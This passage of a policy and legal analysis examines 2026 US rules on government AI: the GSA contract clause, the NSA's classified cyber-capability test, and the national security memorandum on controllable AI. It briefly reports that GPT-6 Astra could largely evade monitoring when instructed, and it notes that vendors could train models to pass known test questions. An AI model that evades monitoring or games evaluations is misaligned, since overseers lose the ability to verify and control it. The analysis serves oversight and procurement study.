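The final clause adds protection for "Government Usage Context". This means records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, if a cyber unit suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one company's routers, the pattern could reveal a planned operation even if no single question did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at GSA's public listening session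 in July.

The clause gives model weights much less protection. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that when a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights", along with copies and backups. That applies to versions the vendor adapted for the government. The clause does not set a security standard for the developer's general model, the one a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal.

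The incident rule might have covered such a theft. The March draft required vendors to report any confirmed or suspected incident to the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. They also had to send daily updates and keep the evidence for 90 days. The draft used the definition of "incident" in federal information security law, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality of "information or an information system". It did not expressly limit the rule to government data. A vendor would have argued that GSA wanted reports about systems that serve the government, not about a research cluster. The June revision kept the rule but renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which strengthens the vendor's argument.

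### Suppliers and liability

The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI. In June GSA divided these companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote separate flow-down terms for each. Nvidia objected that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. It dropped the four roles, and the final clause applies to subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data.

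The contractor must use best efforts to vet those subcontractors and must show that they comply, through contract terms, written attestations or documents from its own checks. It must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning of a material violation.

This approach makes sense for protecting data, but it works poorly for information about the model. Suppose a cloud company runs a model on its own servers and sells an agency access to it. The developer never sees the agency's prompts, so it may not count as a subcontractor under the final definition. The cloud company would have to tell the agency if the model's safeguards were weakened, but the developer, which tests the model and knows when its safeguards change, might have no duty to tell the cloud company.

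GSA also reduced vendors' exposure to decommissioning costs. Under the March draft, if the government ended a contract because the vendor violated the bias principles, the vendor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap. The June text added written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the final text caps the costs at 25 percent of the affected order. The cap probably does not limit damages under the False Claims Act, because those damages come from the statute rather than this clause.

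### The government's right to test

The government may run its own automated tests to check whether a model is safe, accurate and politically neutral, and whether it volunteers ideological material that nobody asked for. It may also test for "other factors" of its own choosing, which is broad enough to include cyberattack or biology capabilities. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for running these tests on the live system.

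BSA, a software industry group, had asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government standards. Its concern is reasonable because a vendor cannot easily contest a bad result on a test it has never seen. But a vendor that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass. The June draft offered a sensible compromise by keeping the tests private until officials relied on them to take action over bias.

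The right to test covers the system "as deployed and configured" for government users, which limits what tests can reveal about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed very few exploit requests with ordinary safeguards but most of them at the access level for vetted cyber defenders. An agency that tested its own office chatbot would see something like the first result. The reported terms do not entitle it to a version without safeguards, so it would learn how well the safeguards work but not what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

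The vendor must also give the agency a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps, the sources it consulted and the models that handled each part of the task, to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model’s internal reasoning". If something went wrong, the summary would help the agency reconstruct what the agent had done, but not predict what it could do under other conditions.

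### What happens when safeguards weaken

Suppose a company develops and hosts a chatbot and sells it to an agency under a contract that contains the October clause. On November 2 the company releases an update under the same product name. On November 9 its safety staff find that the updated model answers many requests for attack code that the old version refused.

The clause requires notice of any "material change that materially increases" output bias, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. This update has decreased the guardrails, so the company must notify the government within seven calendar days of the discovery, by November 16. The notice would naturally go to the contracting officer, whom the June draft named as the recipient of its change notices. The company must describe the change and its purpose, explain how it evaluated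 the change, and list the negative effects it found.

By November 16 the agency's staff may have been using the weaker model for two weeks. As Zava points out, the deadline starts when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning. A company that tests each update before release will find and have to report problems sooner, while one that rarely tests may never identify the change and so never have to report it, because the seven-day rule does not itself require vendors to look for changes.

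Once the agency has the notice, it can suspend use of the model. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the performance problem, whereas the final clause allows it "at any time". If the company knew about the change and said nothing, it would breach the clause. A material breach would also trigger the separate duty to report a violation within 72 hours.

A vendor might also relax safeguards on purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology filters. A vendor that made a change of that size to a model under this clause would probably owe notice, even if it believed the new setting was better for customers. The Association for Competitive Technology objected in August that the "material change" standard was too absolute (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026)). A vendor that adjusts its filters every week will find many changes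 harder to classify than one as large as Anthropic's.

The timing is less clear if the agency buys through a reseller. The duty falls on the contractor, so the seven days most naturally start when the reseller identifies the problem, and the reseller usually learns of it from the developer. If the developer took a month to tell the reseller, the agency might wait more than five weeks without anyone missing a deadline. Resellers can avoid this delay by requiring developers to report such problems within a day or two.

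### Would a jump in cyber capability trigger notice?

A large rise in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would probably not trigger the seven-day notice by itself, because the listed changes all make a model worse or less constrained. If a model became much better at finding software flaws while its safeguards worked as well as before, the vendor would have nothing to report under this part of the clause.

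OpenAI's results show how this could happen. Astra was much better at real attacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with ordinary safeguards it completed a smaller share of exploit requests. If a vendor moved an agency from Sol to Astra, the agency's new model would be far more dangerous if stolen, but its guardrails would appear stronger.

An official could argue that safeguards designed for a weaker model are inadequate for a more capable one, so the guardrails have in effect decreased. That reading is possible but strained, because the clause covers changes that decrease guardrails, not changes that make existing ones inadequate. The argument would be stronger if tests showed that more harmful answers were getting through, but then the vendor would have to give notice because of those answers, regardless of any change in the model's underlying ability.

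The agency may also learn about the new capability from the new model's documentation. Before a vendor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still available. This overlap lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If the documentation includes a system card, the agency can read about the new model's cyber abilities before it switches.

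That is useful, but it does not require the developer to disclose capabilities. The developer decides what goes into the card, and the clause requires only reasonable efforts to provide access. If another company is retiring the model and the contractor does not control the replacement, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of that company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. These rules would not help if the vendor kept the same model but gave it better tools or more computing power, which can also make it much better at attacks.

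GSA could close the gap by adding a material increase in cyber or biological capability to the list of reportable changes. It would then have to specify which test to use and how large an increase must be to count. "Material" is already hard to apply to safeguards and would be harder to apply to capabilities, which each developer measures in its own way.

### Bias, truthfulness and political pressure

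The bias terms drew objections from vendors and civil liberties groups. The March draft called for vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. The June version dropped that qualifier and required them to "ensure" compliance, which no developer can guarantee for a system that produces millions of answers. BSA asked GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other advocacy groups listed the principles among their main concerns in a joint letter.

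GSA removed most references to the principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A vendor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must make it acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the change, according to Will, and said it reflected how unworkable the old requirement was. She also noted that the executive order still binds GSA, which limited how much it could change.

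Vendors must still provide, on request, documents and test methods connected to the principles, although the clause no longer lists them. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause apparently leaves undefined. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the final wording leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

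The new suspension right makes this concern more serious. The government can suspend a model at any time, so an official who objects to its answers does not first have to show that the vendor broke the clause. The power is also useful in an emergency, such as when an update has made the model unsafe. GSA could have limited it to emergencies and required a written reason within a few days, which would have made it harder to use as political pressure.

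Industry groups were not fully satisfied either. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, welcomed many of the October improvements but said several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

### Why GSA used a deviation

GSA used a deviation to bring the clause into use quickly, issuing the text on September 28 and making it mandatory three weeks later. This followed its method for the wider overhaul of its regulations. In the January version of memo RGO-2026-01, GSA (2026) explained that it would first issue changes as deviations, then begin formal rulemaking with a full comment period. A deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws or codifies it. GSA has not announced dates for the formal rulemaking.

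Formal rulemaking would take longer because of 41 U.S.C. 1707, which governs the publication of procurement rules. It applies to rules on spending appropriated funds that have a significant effect beyond the agency's internal procedures, or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. The agency must generally publish such a rule for at least 30 days of public comment, and the rule cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. The agency can waive these requirements if urgent and compelling circumstances make them impracticable, but the rule is then temporary and the agency must still invite comments.

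GSA's June notice in the Federal Register gave the public 47 days to comment on a draft of the clause, and many of the October changes clearly reflect those comments. But the public could not comment on the final text before it took effect, and some of that text was new. For example, the June draft exempted LLMs built into common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. A company selling such a tool could have read the draft, concluded that it was exempt and sent no comments.

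GSA would normally also publish an explanation of which comments it accepted and why, and an analysis of the effect on small businesses, if it issued a formal rule. It does not plan to publish even a marked-up comparison for its deviations, and in its January memo it suggests that readers use AI tools to compare the old and new language. A codified rule would also be more stable, because GSA would have to repeat the rulemaking process to change it.

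The deviation may be open to legal challenge. A vendor could argue that a clause with this much effect on contractors needed advance comment under section 1707. The Florida assessment firm makes a similar argument that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking when it paused CMMC audits. GSA would point to its two rounds of comments and the rulemaking it has promised. A vendor that has already signed a contract containing the clause would have a weaker case because it agreed to the terms.

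The contracting officer decides whether to seek the change in an existing contract. GSA's rules allow it "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor should get something of value in return. A vendor with one ordinary contract can therefore hold out for a better price or refuse. A schedule vendor has less freedom, because GSA updates thousands of schedule contracts together and can make acceptance a condition of staying on the schedule.

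## The 2026 executive order and the NSA's classified test of cyber capability

The GSA clause does not require a vendor to report that its model has become better at cyberattack. An earlier federal rule came closer to requiring this, and it applied to developers whether or not they sold to the government. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the training run, their protections for the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump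 revoked the order in January 2025.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It relies on a classified test and developers' consent, and does not require companies to report anything.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a voluntary framework for developers. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The three must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.

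A model that passes the classified threshold can become a "covered frontier model". The order is unclear about who decides. It requires officials to "determine the threshold" for the label, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that one official will write the standard and also judge who meets it. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials, but not NIST, although NIST helps to shape the process.

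The label covers only cyber capability, so a model would not receive it for being able to help design a new biological weapon. The definition also applies only "for the purposes of this order", so an agency that wanted to use the term in a contract would have to adopt the definition expressly.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered model. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that press accounts often confused this early release with release to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long early access can last, so a model could in theory remain limited to trusted partners indefinitely.

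The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use matter because the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a model given the label would help it do so. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the details are still negotiable and advises developers to read the terms carefully before joining.

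The order is also vague about what "access" means, though it does not ask for weights. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that the NSA could use a model through the company's own service or run a version inside a government environment. A company worried about theft would prefer to keep the model on its own servers, but then the testers would depend on the company to switch off the safeguards.

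Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement through this order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. A separate provision prevents the order from creating enforceable rights for anyone, so a developer could not sue under it over an unwelcome label or a leaked secret.

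Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they cannot stop the NSA from assessing one it can already get. The agency shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate". As Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label carries no penalty for now, but it would matter commercially if agencies used it to decide what to buy.

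### What changed from the May draft

The White House had planned to issue the order in May but called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to relay a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

The draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed government access for up to 90 days, while the signed order allows 30. Little else in section 3 changed, and the draft already contained the disclaimer on licensing word for word.

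Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The law firm Jones Walker was more critical, arguing that officials would not have given up two-thirds of the window so easily if they had believed it contributed seriously to safety. Both may be right. Anthropic published two system cards three weeks apart in September, so a 90-day window could have left several of its models under review at once. But OpenAI's staff needed 41 hours of model running time just to get Astra through one browser's defences, and testers trying many targets with different tools and prompts will use up 30 days quickly.

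### After the August deadline

The White House said it had finished the framework by August 1. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the current draft on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Google and describes these companies as taking part in the process.

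A company that attended the meeting did not necessarily join the programme. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", but he did not name the companies involved. Defense One observed that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun to supply models through the programme. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

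Officials have said almost nothing about the benchmark beyond what the order contains, and have apparently not named any model that carries the label. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack under its own definition, but a buyer cannot tell from that rating whether the NSA's threshold is higher or lower.

Before the framework existed, the government reviewed models case by case. Forlini reports that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before allowing them to return. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model. CAISI has continued its own voluntary testing and, according to NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations.

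VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He also reports that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but gives no names. If he is right, Jones Walker's complaint that the framework lacks the power to reject models fits the order's text better than the government's actual position. Officials would be relying on other powers, such as export controls, or on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with them.

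### Open-weight models

The White House told developers on August 4 that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice.

Pre-release access would be more useful for open models than for closed ones. If the NSA finds something alarming in a closed model after release, the company that runs it can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. The NSA doesn't need a developer's permission to test weights that anyone can download, but by then the test comes too late to do much good. The administration has considered extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's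 *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force will seek views from AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It had adopted its charter by October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

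The task force began with a 120-day deadline, which would fall around mid-February 2027. It also told AI laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

A warning of this kind does not create a legal duty. The FTC has statutory power to order companies to file reports, including developers with no government business, but a demand from the task force is not an FTC order. Clayton's influence is less formal. He oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and a company that sells to those agencies or hopes to will be reluctant to ignore him. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly played a part in Trump's choice of Clayton.

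### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The year's most important publicly known capability disclosure took place outside any contract. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

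The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies acted.

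VandeHei reports that private conversations had been going on since the summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected. In his account, the companies had not broken widely used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

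The NSA disputes at least part of this. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the agency was pushing back on reports of a requested pause. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The accounts conflict over what the government asked for, but agree that the companies told it what they had found.

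The information soon affected policy. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, ahead of a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The deadline is a purchasing rule, since from that date new equipment for national security systems must generally support the listed algorithms. The NSA can therefore already bind commercial sellers to a standard it writes. In this case the NSA publishes the list, so any seller can check its product against it.

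Nothing in the GSA clause, the defence cybersecurity clause or the June order would have required the companies to report the weaknesses. The order's access period applies to models close to release, but the danger here came from knowledge the companies had gained in-house, months before any customer could use the models. The government found out because the companies chose to tell it. They had good reasons to, since their own systems depend on the same encryption and they needed others to replace it quickly. A developer would have had weaker reasons to report a discovery that embarrassed it or that it could exploit commercially.

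### From a label to a purchasing condition

The order does not connect the label to government purchases. An earlier plan came closer. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering requiring the Pentagon to test the safety of models deployed to federal, state and local governments. Neither the May draft nor the signed order contains this requirement.

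An agency could still make the test a condition of its own purchases. The disclaimer in section 3 would not prevent this, because a company that failed to meet the condition could keep developing its model and selling it to everyone else. But section 3 provides no authority for the condition either, so the agency would need a basis in ordinary procurement law. Finding one is harder for a commercial purchase, where a classified test is not customary. Competition statutes also allow restrictive conditions only as far as the agency's needs justify them.

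A solicitation could use the NSA's work in several ways.

| Condition | What the seller would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The NSA has labelled the model a covered frontier model | Shuts out weaker models that could do the job |
| No designation | The NSA has not labelled the model | The NSA may never have tested it |
| Completed test | The NSA has tested this version, whatever the result | The seller depends on the NSA's timetable |
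| Notice | The seller will tell the agency if the model receives the label | The NSA may not tell the seller |

Few buyers have reason to require the label, because it records a finding of dangerous ability and does not certify that a model is safe. A unit that hunts for flaws in military networks might want proof that a model is powerful enough, but an office that wanted a writing assistant would be paying for ability it doesn't need.

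A completed test is the more useful condition. The solicitation would have to specify the model version and whether the NSA tested it with its safeguards switched off. It would also need a fallback in case the NSA took too long, or a seller could lose a contract because of a delay it couldn't control. If the NSA excluded open-weight models from its programme, the condition would disqualify vendors that build on them, contrary to what Cairncross wants.

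Officials might also use the test without a new clause, because GSA's clause already lets the government test a deployed model on any factors it chooses, with its own benchmarks. But staff are not allowed to type classified test questions into a commercial service on an unclassified network. This route therefore works only for models on classified systems, unless the individual questions are unclassified and only the full set or the threshold is secret. For defence purchases, the section 1533 assessment team could also draw on the NSA's results.

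The label would fit best with section 1513 of the same defence law, which does not define "the most highly capable" systems. The Defense Department could put every covered frontier model in the strictest security tier. A developer can encrypt weights and screen its staff without knowing how the NSA made its decision, so secret criteria would do less harm there than in a test that the seller had to pass. The department would still need another criterion for models that are dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking.

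Voluntary participation could also become an informal condition of winning federal contracts. Ropes & Gray warn that programmes with broad industry support tend to become standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face pressure or reputational damage. The link with sales was already visible in August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. A contracting officer who quietly preferred participants would create the same pressure as a written requirement, but a rejected company would have nothing to challenge.

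### Criteria that the seller may not read

Agencies already buy equipment that must meet secret criteria. Computers and displays give off stray signals that an eavesdropper can use to reconstruct data. The government sets classified limits on these signals under a programme called TEMPEST, and manufacturers with cleared staff test their products against the limits. An agency can then ask for certified equipment in a solicitation without disclosing the limits.

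A contract for an AI model could work much the same way. The company first needs a facility clearance, for which an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Investigators look at foreign ownership, and the company's senior managers need personal clearances. The contracting officer then issues a standard form, DD Form 254, that specifies what classified information the contractor will handle and how to protect it. The public part of the contract lists the classified attachment by title and date, and cleared employees read the attachment in an approved room before the company signs.

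An attachment of this kind can be as binding as a public document, because a secret document with a title and a date can pass the *Northrop Grumman* test for incorporation by reference. A company whose cleared lawyer has read the attachment could hardly claim not to have known its terms.

The bigger problems are practical. Employees who have read the criteria are not allowed to discuss them with uncleared colleagues, who may be the engineers who would have to change the model. Frontier laboratories employ many foreign nationals, who generally cannot get clearances. One benefit is that engineers who have never seen the questions cannot train a model to answer them. But if the model fails, its developers may not learn why. Small companies without a sponsor could not bid.

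If even the company's cleared staff may not see the criteria, a contract can still make payment depend on someone else's decision, as building contracts do with an architect's certificate. A seller could promise to obtain a completed NSA assessment, or accept that the agency may cancel if the NSA applies the label. The seller would be taking a commercial risk on an outcome that both sides could verify.

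Making the seller promise that its model "meets the NSA's criteria" would be much less sensible, because the seller has never seen those criteria. It could not price the promise or tell whether it was keeping it. The promise would also do little for the government under the False Claims Act, because prosecutors could hardly prove that the seller knew it was false. A dated certificate from the NSA would be better evidence than the seller's promise.

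Competition law also generally requires solicitations to state the significant factors on which the agency will judge bids. An agency could list the NSA's assessment as a factor and send the details only to cleared bidders. If it marked a company down for something the solicitation did not mention, the company would have good grounds for a protest.

Disputes after award could be harder to resolve. Cleared judges and lawyers can handle many classified cases, but some secrets are too sensitive even for them. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft and blamed the contractors for failing to deliver it. The contractors replied that the government had withheld stealth knowledge they needed. The Supreme Court held that a full trial of that defence would expose state secrets, and it granted neither side relief. The Navy could not recover about $1.35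 billion in payments, and the contractors could not collect what they said it still owed them. A dispute over a failed AI test could end the same way, which would favour whichever side held the money at the time.

The benchmark will also change, because the order directs officials to "maintain" it. A model that passed in January might fail in June even if its weights had not changed. A contract would have to specify a dated version of the test, as the defence cybersecurity clause now does for SP 800-171, and establish when the seller has to meet a newer version.

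### Secrecy and its critics

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test secret, apart from the risk that developers would train their models on the questions. The questions might reveal security flaws that the NSA knows about and wants to keep for its own operations, and publishing the threshold would show other governments what level of ability worries the agency.

Cairncross defends flexibility more than secrecy. He told the August conference that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process, and he wants a structure that lets officials and companies exchange information and respond quickly. Speed is a fair argument against two years of rulemaking but a weak one for keeping the framework secret. Officials can revise a published document just as often, as GSA did when it publicly rewrote its AI clause twice in seven months.

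Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Forlini, and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A Semafor columnist compared the framework with drug approval and car safety tests, which nobody would trust if the whole process were secret, but suspected that the government had little to hide yet. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* on a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the testing framework from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group.

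Smaller laboratories object on commercial grounds. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, accepted that an opaque benchmark could let officials pick winners and losers when choosing trusted partners. They thought the risk was worth taking because, without the order, officials would get access through back channels on terms that varied by case. Their argument is weaker now that the framework's terms are also secret.

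The public may be losing another source of evidence. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Agencies without cleared staff could read and use findings such as CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models.

Neil Chilson, a colleague of Koopman's at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish who may apply, how long a test takes, what the label means and how a developer can ask for reconsideration without revealing the test questions. Any agency that wanted to include the test in a solicitation would need most of that information to be public, because bidders cannot plan for a procedure they know nothing about.

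The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside check on the classified test. The Defense Department would appoint assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and government officials would keep the final decision. Another round of assessment would take time, and the access period is only 30 days, but the centres could review the benchmark before any model arrived. Companies that are not allowed to read the classified criteria would at least know that someone outside the NSA had read them.

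## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence

The executive order of June 2, 2026 made the NSA's classified test of AI models voluntary for developers and did not tie it to federal purchases. Three days later, President Trump signed a memorandum on the AI that defence and intelligence agencies buy and use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs those agencies to write security practices and test methods for AI, and to stop companies from switching off or altering the systems they supply. It covers the "national security enterprise", which means the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has another national security role. Like an executive order, the memorandum binds officials but does not bind the companies that sell to them.

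### The four tests

Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each word.

| Test | Definition | Evidence an agency could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Error rates on the agency's own task |
| Robust | It maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | Results with unfamiliar, damaged or hostile inputs |
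| Steerable | People can "shape the internal behavior" of the system so that it pursues given objectives | Tests of how well it follows instructions, including unusual ones |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | Activity logs, and drills in which staff stop the system |

These definitions concern whether a system does what the government wants. A model could write working attack code whenever someone asked, stop when told to, and still pass all four tests. An agency would learn something about the model's abilities from testing its performance, but the developer would not have to report what the model could do for a criminal or a foreign spy.

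Before anyone can apply the tests, officials also have to decide how many errors they will accept for each job, because no language model performs "without failure". An error rate that is fine for sorting documents would be far too high for choosing targets. Steerability is the vaguest of the four tests, because "internal behavior" could mean what happens inside the model or how it responds to instructions, which a vendor can demonstrate much more easily. Controllability depends on monitoring, which GPT-6 Astra could largely evade when OpenAI told it to.

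*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that in practice, the standard means the agency tests a secure system before deployment, monitors it while it runs, and can cut it off the moment it goes wrong. He adds that a standard's value depends on how well it can be verified.

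### Who writes and reviews the standards

The memorandum assigns most of this work to the bodies that already protect secret systems.

| Document | Writers | Due in 2026 | Reviewers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | CNSS and the OMB director | September 3 | None named | Not specified |
| Annex on sensitive issues | Not named | September 3 | None named | Classified |
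| Risk strategy and baseline AI security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Secretary and NSA director | October 3 | The president's science adviser, national security adviser, OMB director and National Cyber Director | After review |
| Methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation | Defense Secretary, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | October 3 | The science adviser and National Cyber Director | After review, "where appropriate" |

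The governance policy applies to agencies that use AI and must include reporting requirements. It should match M-25-21, OMB's memorandum on civilian agencies' use of AI, as far as appropriate. M-25-21 requires those agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment. If the new policy has a similar rule, an agency that cannot run the tests itself will have to get the results from its vendor.

The baseline security practices matter more for model weights. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protection of the whole "AI technology stack", including chips, data centres, training data, models and applications, "from design through deployment". Practices that followed this definition closely could apply to the computers on which a developer trains its models. But officials are writing them for the national security enterprise, which does not include commercial laboratories, so a contract would have to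 extend them to the developer. The Defense Department could do that through the AI security framework that Congress ordered in section 1513.

The test methods could supply the agreed AI tests that contracts now lack. Verification normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. With standard methods for both, a contract could name a dated procedure. The methods must also cover "conformity verification", or checking a system against a standard, for high-security AI. Officials may classify some of the methods, which would cause sellers the same difficulties as the NSA's secret benchmark.

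NIST has no assigned part in any of these documents. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, is not among the fifteen officials to whom Trump sent the memorandum. The NSA director, by contrast, helps write both October documents and runs the classified cyber test.

The drafters can draw on existing guidance. According to the NSA's *News & Highlights*, the agency and its partners released guidance on AI data security in May 2025 and on AI in operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment) in December 2025.

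### How a standard reaches a vendor

A week after NSPM-11, Trump reorganised CNSS, the committee that was supposed to write the governance policy. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* of June 12 replaced directives from 1990 and 2022. It re-established the committee with four members: the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA director, each acting through a senior technology or security official. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. The Commerce Secretary may recommend an adviser but has no seat.

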